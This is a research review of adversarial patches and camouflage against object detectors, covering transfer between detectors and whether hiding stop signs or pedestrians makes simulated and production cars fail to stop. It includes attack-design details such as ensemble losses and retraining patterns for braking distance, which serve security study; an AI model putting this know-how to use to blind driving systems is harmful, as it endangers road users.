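Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, tried to measure how much effect a patch loses when it has to look inconspicuous. Their patches were meant to hide nearby objects from YOLOv3. In one street photograph, a conventional patch of 80 × 80 pixels removed every detection. Training the patch and the GAN together could produce a patch that looked like a flower, but it was weaker than the conventional ones. Updating the generator in a different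 order suppressed more detections nearby, but the patch no longer looked like a flower.

A pretrained generator did better, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude that it produces realistic patches about as strong as conventional ones. Their example with a small flower generator suggests that some trade-off between realism and strength remains. A 100 × 100 pixel patch made the detector miss the cyclist it covered and a car behind, but only lowered a neighbouring car's score from 0.76 to 0.53, and the patch grew darker as training went on. All of these tests used image files.

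Biton and colleagues did print natural-looking patches, using an earlier GAN-based attack on a potted plant:

| Detector | No patch | In the file | Printed | Projected and optimised in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| RetinaNet | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| SSD | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

The printed patches had practically no effect. The printed DPatch stickers didn't lower the detectors' confidence in a potted plant either, so the patches' natural look may not be the reason. The patch was also only 4 cm square, on a plant 34 cm high.

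Lowering the lens sticker's opacity makes it less visible but weakens the attack. In digital images, the average precision for stop signs was 93.85% when the sticker's ovals had a maximum opacity of 10%, 51.75% at 50%, and 36.55% at 90%. The more opaque stickers also impaired detection of other objects, whose average precision fell from 98.26% to 81.93% and then 70.45%. This makes it more likely that someone will notice a fault in the camera.

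## Does a pattern made for one detector work on another?

An attacker who cannot access the target detector's parameters, for example because the detector runs inside a commercial car, can optimise the pattern on a surrogate detector. This needs no queries to the target, but *ColorFD* points out that how well the pattern transfers depends strongly on how similar the two detectors are.

### Why a pattern may or may not carry over

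Let g_A be the gradient of the hiding loss on surrogate A with respect to the pattern's pixels, and g_B the gradient on target B. The attacker lowers the surrogate's loss with a small step, changing the pattern by −α · g_A. The target's loss then changes by about

−α · ⟨g_A, g_B⟩,

where ⟨g_A, g_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If this sum is positive, the step also helps against the target. If it is zero, the step does nothing there, and if it is negative, the target finds the object more easily than before. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, measure the agreement by dividing the sum by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. For a pattern of two pixels, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The measure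 only describes a single step, so a high value at the start doesn't guarantee that the finished pattern will transfer.

Two detectors may share weaknesses because they were trained on the same photographs, usually COCO, or because they extract similar features. *ColorFD* tested where on an aircraft plain coloured squares most disrupted detection in aerial images. The wings and the front of the fuselage stood out for YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. All three were trained on the same aerial dataset, so the result can't separate the effect of shared data from that of the aircraft's shape. Even when detectors are vulnerable in the same places, the most effective pattern may differ between them.

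The later steps of detection make transfer harder because detectors differ in the number, size and position of their candidate boxes, and in how they score them. A patch that suppresses all of the surrogate's candidates may still leave one of the target's above the threshold, which is enough for a detection.

### The first systematic test

Thys and colleagues had tried their patch only on YOLO v2, the detector they made it for. Wu, Lim and colleagues then measured transfer systematically in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. They trained patches on 10,000 COCO photographs of people, using YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN as surrogates. One version (R50-C4) proposes regions from features at a single resolution, the other (R50-FPN) from features at several. The table gives the average precision (AP) for "person" with each patch pasted into the image files, so a lower figure means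 a stronger attack:

| Patch made on | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| No patch | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |

A plain grey patch alone costs the detectors 16 to 33 points, so the fair baseline for transfer is the grey row. The share of the effect that carries over is then

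(AP with grey − AP with the transferred patch) / (AP with grey − AP with the target's own patch).

On YOLOv3, this share is 99% for the YOLOv2 patch, 53% for the R50-FPN patch and 17% for the R50-C4 patch. YOLO patches work well on Faster R-CNN, but Faster R-CNN patches work less well on YOLOv3. The best surrogate is not always the detector most like the target. On R50-FPN, the YOLOv2 patch reaches 108%, so it beat the patch made with full knowledge of that detector. This is possible because the search doesn't always find the best pattern, and it may come closer to it on YOLOv2.

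Wu and colleagues also retrained each detector from scratch, producing copies with the same architecture but different parameters. Three of the four patches worked at least as well on the copy as on the original. But the YOLOv3 patch worked less well on the copy, which had an AP of 36.1 compared with 17.8 for the original, so knowing the exact architecture doesn't guarantee transfer either.

### Other classes, other photographs and real prints

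The same study tested patches trained to hide people, horses or buses on all 20 classes of the VOC benchmark. Averaged over the classes, the AP was 75.4 without a patch, 18.0 with a plain grey patch, 5.3 with the person patch, 14.5 with the bus patch and 15.9 with the horse patch. The person patch lowered AP more than grey did on every class, possibly because people appear next to most other things in the training photographs. The other two were barely better than grey on average, and horses were easier to detect with the horse patch (AP 27.9) than with the grey one (22.7). Most of the apparent transfer between classes here comes from covering the object.

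Patches trained on COCO also worked on photographs from VOC and INRIA, and on detectors trained on VOC instead of COCO. Transfer therefore doesn't require the surrogate and the target to share a training set.

Wu and colleagues then printed ten patches as posters and photographed people holding them in 15 places, at two distances and two poster heights. The YOLOv2 patch again lowered AP the most. R50-FPN was barely affected, while FCOS, which none of the patches had been trained on, was the most vulnerable. Plain posters did not fool FCOS, so the pattern mattered. The YOLOv2 patch also worked poorly upside down, which suggests that the detectors react to the specific pattern and not to any similarly busy texture.

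The results changed when the researchers put the patterns on clothes. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern fooled YOLOv2 about half the time but worked poorly against other detectors. FCOS, which posters fooled most easily, largely resisted the clothes. The researchers suspect that a patterned shirt looks more like the clothing in the training photographs than a poster does. A detector that resists a pattern in one form may therefore be fooled by it in another.

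### Training on several detectors at once

A pattern can fit its surrogate too closely, and the obvious remedy is to train it on an ensemble of several detectors. The ensemble loss in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* is the average, over photographs and random transformations, of

Σ over i, j of max(S_i^(j) + 1, 0)²,

where S_i^(j) is detector j's raw score for candidate i. A score of −1 or less adds nothing, a score of 0 adds 1 and a score of 2 adds 9, so the patch wastes no effort on candidates that are already well below the threshold.

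The ensembles did not clearly help. A patch trained on both YOLOv2 and R50-FPN left YOLOv3, which was not used in training, with an AP of 39.0. That is hardly better than the patch trained on R50-FPN alone (40.2) and far worse than the one trained on YOLOv2 alone (18.1). This is likely because the surrogates' gradients conflict. If brightening a pixel lowers one detector's loss but raises the other's, no small change to that pixel lowers both.

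Two methods from 2026 deal with this by weighting the surrogates, but in opposite ways. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, train a patch called AdvAD on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. If L_m is the loss on detector m and α_m its weight, each step changes the weight to

α_m − η · L_m,

where η is a small constant, and then rescales all the weights. A detector that is still hard to fool therefore counts for less. The method of Liu, Wang and colleagues, JMOF, gives hard detectors more weight instead. Neither rule has strong evidence behind it. When Zhu and colleagues switched their weighting off, mAP rose by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

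JMOF computes a texture for a whole car in a driving simulator. It divides the texture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Within each square, it makes the surrogates' gradients perpendicular to one another and equal in length so that they can't cancel out. It then adds them using the weights.

Liu and colleagues also studied which surrogates to combine. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are closely related, worked much worse together than combinations that included YOLOv3 or a transformer. Transfer improved as the number of surrogates rose from two to four, but a fifth added little because its gradients resembled those of the others. When only one surrogate was used, Swin-T transferred better to convolutional detectors than YOLOv3 did, although YOLOv3 is itself convolutional. Swin-T has a transformer backbone (the part that extracts features), but its gradients were closer than YOLOv3's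 to those of the convolutional detectors.

### Three attempts to raise transfer in 2026

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* presents TriPatch, which instead uses one surrogate at a time. Its loss has three main terms: one lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, one reduces their overlap with the real person, and one penalises confident boxes that overlap each other. The idea is that if a patch attacks only the confidence, other parts of the detector can make up for it.

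The results for the three methods are below. The TriPatch figures are averages over all eight training detectors and all 56 pairs of different detectors.

| | TriPatch | AdvAD | JMOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2026 | April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Pattern | patch on pedestrians | patch on objects of all classes | texture on a car |
| Surrogates | one of eight detectors | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet |
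| Unseen targets | the other seven | SSD | other convolutional and transformer models |
| Measure | mAP (lower is stronger) | mAP (lower is stronger) | share of images with a score below 50% (higher is stronger) |
| Result on training models | 10.4% on INRIA, 3.8% on COCO | 23.6% and 29.3% on COCO | 76.8% |
| Result on unseen models | 16.4% on INRIA, 10.5% on COCO | 32.1% on COCO | 82.1% and 80.0% |
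| Plain or random control | none | grey, noise and white | none |

The TriPatch paper states that the attack is generally more effective on INRIA than on COCO, but its own figures show the opposite. It also contradicts itself about which side of its results table lists the targets. A patch made on YOLOv2 cuts Faster R-CNN's mAP on INRIA to 1.15% according to the table's heading, but to 44.25% according to the text. The text's reading is more plausible because it makes Faster R-CNN the hardest target for seven of the eight patches, and Faster R-CNN also resists its own patch better than the other detectors resist theirs. The averages above are the same on either reading.

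### What a fair transfer test needs

A convincing test tries the pattern on target detectors that were not used to make it and whose architectures differ from the surrogate's. It also compares the pattern with a plain or random one of the same size and reports a result for each target detector.

TriPatch provides limited evidence of transfer to unrelated detectors, because seven of the eight it uses belong to the YOLO series and none is a transformer. Its comparison with earlier attacks gives TriPatch's results only on the detectors it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show that TriPatch transfers better.

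AdvAD's main results include only one unseen detector, but Zhu and colleagues also trained patches on the other pairs of their three detectors. This gives a small test in which each detector is left out once. The figures are mAP on COCO:

| Detector left out | White patch | Patch made without this detector | Patch made on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 52.1% | 32.1% | 30.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.6% | 33.9% | 29.4% |
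| YOLOv5 | 53.8% | 28.2% | 22.9% |

Even on the detector left out of training, the patches lower mAP by 12 to 26 points more than a white patch does, and including that detector adds only 1 to 5 points. This is good evidence of transfer, but only among three convolutional detectors. The choice of surrogates also can't explain some of the variation in the results. YOLOv5 scored 33.1% with a patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD, but 28.2% with one trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD, which didn't include YOLOv5. Zhu and colleagues chose YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as the best pair by the average over all three detectors. That pair leads by only 0.17 points, and two of the three figures in the average come from the surrogates themselves.

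JMOF has the widest range of targets, but those targets are not fully independent of the attack. Liu and colleagues picked the surrogates by comparing the gradients of every model in a pool, and the models they didn't pick became the targets. A real attacker with no access to the target couldn't compute its gradients. The selection rule also makes the test easier. Each step adds the model that least resembles those already chosen, so every model left over resembles some surrogate at least as closely as the last one chosen did. This may partly explain why the camouflage worked better on unseen models than on the surrogates, though the surrogates may also just be harder to fool.

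The source and target detectors can also overlap in a less obvious way, by sharing training data. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* describes its transfer tests from YOLOv10 to other YOLO models as "gray box" because all the models were trained on the same dataset. Few transfer tests would be fully black-box by that standard.

TriPatch has no plain or random control. Its mAP starts at 100% by definition, and some of the fall must come from covering the pedestrian. JMOF compares the camouflaged car with a normal one, not with a car in a random texture. In simulator tests by Lian and colleagues, random noise on a car halved one detector's mAP.

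In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches made for image classifiers lowered the mAP of five detectors by only 3 to 4 points. Patches combined with image noise lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 36.9% to 20.9% and YOLOv8's from 36.7% to 15.9%, which the paper presents as transfer of the combined attack. But the table has no control with noise alone, and noise may well account for most of the drop.

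A result for each target detector is more informative than an average, which can hide large differences. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) compares its patterns with reference patterns, which is a sound control, but its mean drop in AP of about 0.37 covers many YOLO models. Compared with plain grey, Wu and colleagues' R50-C4 patch lowered AP by an average of 12 points on the other three detectors, but the drop was 19 points on R50-FPN, a close relative of R50-C4, and only 8 on YOLOv3.

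JMOF mainly reports averages over groups of detectors, but one experiment gives results for individual detectors. A texture made on Swin-T and YOLOv3 cut the AP of Swin-T from 93.8% to 41.5%, that of the unseen Cascade R-CNN from 89.8% to 21.8%, and that of an unseen DINO model from 80.7% to 16.6%. Both unseen detectors lost more AP than the surrogate Swin-T, which is strong evidence of transfer, although this experiment also lacked a control texture.

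Results for individual targets also show whether a change to the method improves transfer or only makes the attack stronger overall. Liu and colleagues credit much of JMOF's transfer to a loss term that flattens the detectors' internal features. Removing it lowered success by 13 points on convolutional targets and 15 on transformers, but by 19 on the surrogates, so the term helps most where no transfer is needed. In AdvAD, removing the classification term made the patch weaker on Faster R-CNN, a surrogate, but stronger on the unseen SSD, lowering its mAP from 32.1% to 30.3%.

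There is less evidence from real cameras. Liu and colleagues put their camouflage on a 1:18 model car and report success rates of 65.7% on the surrogates, 72.8% on convolutional targets and 70.6% on transformers, about 10 points lower than in the simulator. Zhu and colleagues show example photographs but give no counts. The TriPatch paper gives success rates for a printed patch at up to 1.5 metres, but doesn't name the detector.

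## Does fooling the detector change what the whole system does?

A detector's boxes are only an input to the rest of a driving system. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car will fail to stop only if the tracker and planner don't correct the error. Some cars also have a memory of signs already seen, or other sensors, which may correct it.

A tracker links an object's boxes across frames. It starts a track after the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after R consecutive frames without a matching box. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists H = 4 and R = 6 for Baidu's Apollo driving software, and H = 4 and R = 40 for a research tracker. Suppose a patch has a 60% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the other frames. The chance that it hides the sign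 in six given consecutive frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. For 40 frames, the chance is about one in 750 million. If the patch hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chances are 53% and 1.5%.

The planner decides when to brake. Leaving out reaction time, a car that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop:

| Speed | Hard braking (6.0 m/s²) | Gentler braking (3.4 m/s²) |
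|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

If the tracker already has the sign when the car reaches its stopping distance, the car can stop in time. A patch that works only close up therefore takes effect too late to prevent the stop, while one that works only from far away delays detection. Delay still matters, because a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres every half second. *RACF* (2026), a framework for making autonomous cars more resilient, therefore treats late braking as a failure of the car and records the braking delay in each trial.

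Other sensors help with some objects more than others. LiDAR, a laser scanner, can pick up a pedestrian whose shirt fools the camera-based detector, but it can't read the word on a stop sign. Wang and colleagues expect such cross-checks to make attacks harder but not impossible.

### Stop signs in a simulator

Wang and colleagues tested whether published hiding attacks would make a simulated car run a stop sign. They used RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (Zhao and colleagues) and FTE (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*). They printed full-size signs, set them up at the roadside and filmed them from distances of 45 metres down to 4 metres. They then calculated a detection rate for each of nine distance ranges, using at least 400 frames per range.

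A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign while the program randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates. The rest of the system was a standard tracker, Apollo's planner, and controllers for steering and speed. Crossing the stop line counted as a violation. The researchers made ten runs for each setting, at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine ranges. The plain-sign figures come from averaging the study's detection rates in the same way.

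| Attack and detector | Plain sign missed | Attacked sign missed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
| SIB on YOLOv3 | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues stress that an attack with over 70% success per frame caused no violations. The plain-sign column suggests that much of this gap arose because YOLOv2 often missed the sign even without an attack. It never found the plain sign beyond 20 metres, so five of the nine ranges counted as almost perfect successes for RP2 regardless of the pattern. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the plain one, so the tracker and planner had very little to correct.

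The other attacks had a larger effect, but mostly at distances that don't matter for stopping in time. At 30 mph the car needs 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in only 9.6% of frames, so the tracker had picked up the sign before the car needed to brake.

The zeros also depend on assuming hard braking. With the gentler rate, FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the pattern, because the researchers give no plain-sign result for this test. The car needs 36 metres to stop at that rate, and between 35 and 40 metres YOLOv5 found even the plain sign in only a quarter of frames.

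The random deletions may make the attacks look weaker than they are. The program chose deletions separately for each frame, but real misses tend to come in longer runs, and long runs cause a tracker to drop an object.

### The same attacks, aimed at the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacks to account for the whole system. Earlier attacks simulated all sizes of the sign in the image equally often. When a car drives at a steady speed, its camera captures many more frames of a small, distant sign than of a large, close one. Since the sign's size s in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, the share of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². The researchers sampled sizes from this distribution and left out distances at which braking would come too late or the detector couldn't detect the sign anyway.

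| Attack and detector | Sign missed, original | Sign missed, retrained | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The original patterns caused no violations in any of these settings. The study leaves out the combinations marked with a dash because the car also ran plain stop signs there. The 10% figure required an additional smoothness term in the loss.

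The retrained patterns increased the share of frames in which the sign was hidden by only 17 to 21 percentage points, but violations rose from zero to 72% on average. The outcome depends on whether the tracker loses the sign before the braking distance, so a moderate improvement at the right distance can change it completely. The per-frame average is therefore a poor predictor of what the car will do, and it can understate or overstate the danger.

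The study also simulated pedestrians wearing the T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues. Averaged over three detectors and three speeds, even the original pattern caused collisions in 47% of runs, and the retrained one in 82%. With YOLOv5, the original pattern caused collisions in 0%, 10% and 60% of runs at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The finding that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system thus applies only to stop signs. The collision rates are probably higher than they would be for a real car, because the simulated car had no LiDAR, and the researchers measured detection by adding the patterns to video digitally. They list no collision rate for a pedestrian in plain clothes.

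### Four production cars

These attacks were all white-box, whereas an attack on a production car usually has to rely on transfer. The same group tested transfer in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), published at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models that read road signs and show them to the driver. They name five models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't reveal which four they tested. Two of the cars recognise stop signs, three recognise speed limits, and one recognises both.

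The researchers recreated RP2, SIB and FTE, because nobody had released the code, and generated each attack's pattern using two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Five pairs of car and sign brought the total to 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. For safety, they drove at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

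| Attack and surrogate | Transfer rate in the original paper | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, YOLOv5 | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
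| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, but neither hid the speed limit sign from it.

The two percentages measure different things, because the original papers report the share of frames in which another research detector missed the sign, while the car test measured the share of whole drives in which the display never showed it. FTE's 89.8% also reflects a fairly easy kind of transfer. It matches the average over four detectors that Jia and colleagues had trained on the same road-sign dataset as their surrogate, and a manufacturer's training data is probably quite different.

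Jia and colleagues also reported fooling a real car, an unnamed 2021 model, which displayed no speed limit after passing their altered 40 km/h sign. In a separate road test at 20 to 30 km/h, their pattern hid the sign from their own YOLOv5 detector in 96.48% of 824 frames. But their attack, FTE, fooled none of the four cars in the later study. The researchers who ran the earlier car tests told Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack only once.

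Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### A memory for signs

To find out why the attacks failed, the researchers parked each car in front of an ordinary sign, showed the sign for one to three seconds and then hid it. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present in every trial, while Car 1 never did. A tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds, but these three cars evidently store a sign until they have passed it.

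With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work every time the car could store the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Let d be the distance at which the detector normally first finds the sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time in which the system can store a sign. The approach then consists of m = d / (v · t) segments, each with one chance to store it. If the attack succeeds in segment j with probability fⱼ, and the segments are independent, then

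- hiding succeeds with probability f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ,
- appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ).

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five segments, a hiding attack, which must succeed in all five, works 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time, while an appearing attack, which must succeed in at least one, works 96.9% of the time. A per-frame count would give a 50% success rate for both.

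Researchers normally measure success over n fixed distance ranges, which rarely match these segments. Wang and colleagues therefore raise each measured rate fᵢ to the power m/n, so that it counts for the right number of segments:

SysHA = Π fᵢ^(m/n) for hiding, and SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n) for appearing.

They applied the hiding metric to printed stop signs filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away, with no real car involved. For each attack they tested the detector it was made for and six others:

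| Attack | Hidden per frame, own detector | Weakest distance range | SysHA, own detector | Hidden per frame, six others | SysHA, six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

When success rates are multiplied, the lowest ones have the most effect on the result. FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres, but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where the car would store it in memory. However, RP2's fall from 56.8% to 6.6% exaggerates the effect of memory. Its per-frame rates are the same as in the 2023 study, where YOLOv2 missed the sign in 49.6% of frames over these distances even without an attack.

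RP2 and FTE have higher system-level rates on unfamiliar detectors than on the detectors they were designed to attack, which seems odd. Averaging may explain this, because if one of the six detectors misses the sign at every distance, its product stays high and pulls up the average.

System-level metrics reverse the usual ranking of hiding attacks above appearing attacks. Per frame, the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded about three times as often on its own detector as their appearing attack did. At the system level, the appearing attack reached 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%, compared with 64.2% and 12.4% on the six other detectors. Refining an appearing attack may also improve system-level results less than the per-frame gains suggest. When Wang and colleagues added separate near and far patterns, taken from Zhao and colleagues, to RP2's appearing attack, its per-frame success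 rose by 22 points, but its SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

Memory has a less predictable effect on relabelling. An attack that makes the detector read a false speed limit has to fool it close to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones, but far from the sign if the car keeps the first reading. The researchers did not test which rule the cars follow.

### Does memory explain why the attacks failed?

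The results from the cars support this explanation only weakly. All six patterns failed on Car 1, which has no lasting memory, while Car 2, which has one, was the only car that any pattern fooled. Four cars are too few to conclude that memory makes no difference, but something else must have protected Car 1. The simplest explanation is that the patterns didn't transfer to its detector. The scoring was also strict for attacks on a car without memory, since an attack counted as failed if the car displayed the stop sign at any point before passing it.

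The formula assumes that segments are independent, but neighbouring views of the same sign are correlated. With five segments at 50% each, the formula gives hiding a 3.1% success rate. Without independence, the rate could be as low as 0%, if the attack failed in at least one segment of every drive, or as high as 50%, if it worked in either every segment of a drive or none. The range for appearing is 50% to 100%.

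The conclusion holds for two of the attacks despite this objection. If a single detected frame is enough to store the sign, an attack can't hide the sign for a whole drive more often than it hides it at the distance where it works worst. That limits RP2 to about 10% and FTE to about 3%, however strongly the views are correlated. For SIB the limit is 56.6%, so the estimate of 45.1% is less informative.

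But nobody outside the manufacturers knows whether one frame is enough. The memory test shows only that one second is. The answer matters a great deal, as does the speed of the car. Suppose an attack hides the sign 90% of the time at every distance up to 30 metres:

| Speed | Time needed to store a sign | Segments | Hiding succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 1 second | 2.7 | 75% |
| 25 mph | 0.05 seconds | 54 | 0.3% |
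| 5 mph | 1 second | 13 | 24% |

The published SysHA values average over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, so they mix cases as different as the first two rows. The last row is relevant to the cars themselves. At 5 mph, a car has five times as many chances to store the sign as at 25 mph, which makes hiding the sign harder. By the researchers' formula, some of the 28 combinations that failed in the parking structure might work at normal speed.

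The metric also uses the per-frame rate as if it were the rate for a whole segment. At 20 frames per second, an attack that has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently, hides it in all 20 frames of a one-second segment only 12% of the time. SysHA is therefore too high if the system stores the sign after detecting it in a single frame, but too low if the system needs to detect it in many frames in a row.

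Three runs per combination are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the true rate were 63%, three failures in a row would happen 5% of the time, so 0 of 3 is compatible with any rate up to 63% (a one-sided 95% bound). Likewise, 3 of 3 is compatible with any rate above 37%, so "100% reliable" is too strong. Wang and colleagues reply that the result could have changed at many moments in every drive and never did. This is a reasonable argument that repeat drives in the same conditions would give the same result, but it doesn't extend to other light or speeds. They add that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours per car, during which the light would change.

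Even if the 30 combinations were independent trials, 2 successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 21%, still far below 51.6%. The study therefore gives good evidence that published hiding patterns rarely work on an unfamiliar car at low speed, but much weaker evidence about why.

### The 2019 test on a real car

An earlier road test had a much higher success rate. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, engineers at the car-electronics company Harman placed altered speed-limit signs around a test track in the Negev desert and recorded the output of an unnamed production car's sign reader. They drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h (19 to 43 mph). About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

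The engineers had preselected these signs. They first showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from various distances and angles, and ran the pictures through a classifier that they hadn't used to make the signs. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it recognised the original sign. The engineers then chose by hand which of these to print. So the 40% success rate applies to preselected signs, while the 6.67% covers patterns that nobody had screened this way.

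The two studies also define success differently. The 2019 attacks were meant to change the speed limit the car displayed. If the car displayed nothing, the engineers counted the attack as a failure, because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a sensible response. In the later study, a blank display counted as a success. The 2019 count also includes signs that froze the sign reader for about a minute, which the engineers had not expected and couldn't explain.

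Despite these differences, in both tests a given pattern tended to fool a given car either on nearly every drive or on none. If each drive were a series of independent chances, we would expect more mixed results, at least for attacks of middling strength, so this is another reason to doubt the independence assumption. It also means that a car can be highly vulnerable to a few patterns even when the average success rate over many patterns is low.

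Before making the patterned lens sticker described earlier, Zolfi and colleagues put plain coloured film, with no optimised pattern, on the camera lens of a Tesla. With red film, the car's driver-assistance system misread a stop sign, and with cyan film it identified a red traffic light as green.

The studies by Harman and by Wang and colleagues measured what the sign reader reported, and neither tested whether a car would brake or change speed as a result. In a car that only informs the driver, the driver can still see the sign.

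### When a false detection isn't enough

An appearing attack can make a driving agent report a false stop sign without making the car stop, as *Dynamic Deception* (2026) showed in simulation. A pedestrian carried a patch meant to look like a stop sign to SimLingo, an agent that turns camera images into driving decisions. In one scenario, the agent reported a stop sign an average of 18.2 times per run and a pedestrian only 3.5 times. Yet a single pedestrian never brought the car to a full stop in ten runs. When pedestrians acted together, the best arrangement stopped it in half of the runs.

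*Dynamic Deception* also used a control picture, a camellia without the patch. On the surrogate model, the picture with the patch succeeded 32.57% of the time and the plain camellia 0.66%. But the driving agent reported more stop signs than pedestrians with the plain camellia too, so the extra stop-sign reports are not all due to the optimised pattern.

Some newer systems have no separate detector to fool. An end-to-end planner turns camera images directly into a path for the car, so an attacker has to change the path itself. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a patch on four such planners, using recorded drives. On one drive, the attack success rate was 100% for all four, but the collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of them and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. A random texture also had a 100% success rate on one planner, but it left all collision rates unchanged. An attack can evidently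 succeed by the paper's definition without causing more collisions, so the collision rate is more useful. Across the larger set of drives, collisions occurred in 13.6% of cases with the patch and 38.4% when the attacker could alter the pixels of every frame.

### Use outside research

Web and news reports don't appear to document anyone using an optimised patch against cars in public traffic. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a driver whose car fails to display a speed limit would probably blame the car, and few people would inspect the sign.

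People make and wear patterns to evade surveillance. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes clothing and car wraps by the cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen that can hinder some surveillance algorithms. *Artist creates camouflage shirt that's specially designed to fool AI surveillance cameras* (Edwards, 2026) reports on a shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert with a pattern aimed at YOLO detectors. According to the article, the shirt can make the wearer effectively disappear from certain systems. That limit matters because the sweatshirts in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* transferred poorly to other detectors.

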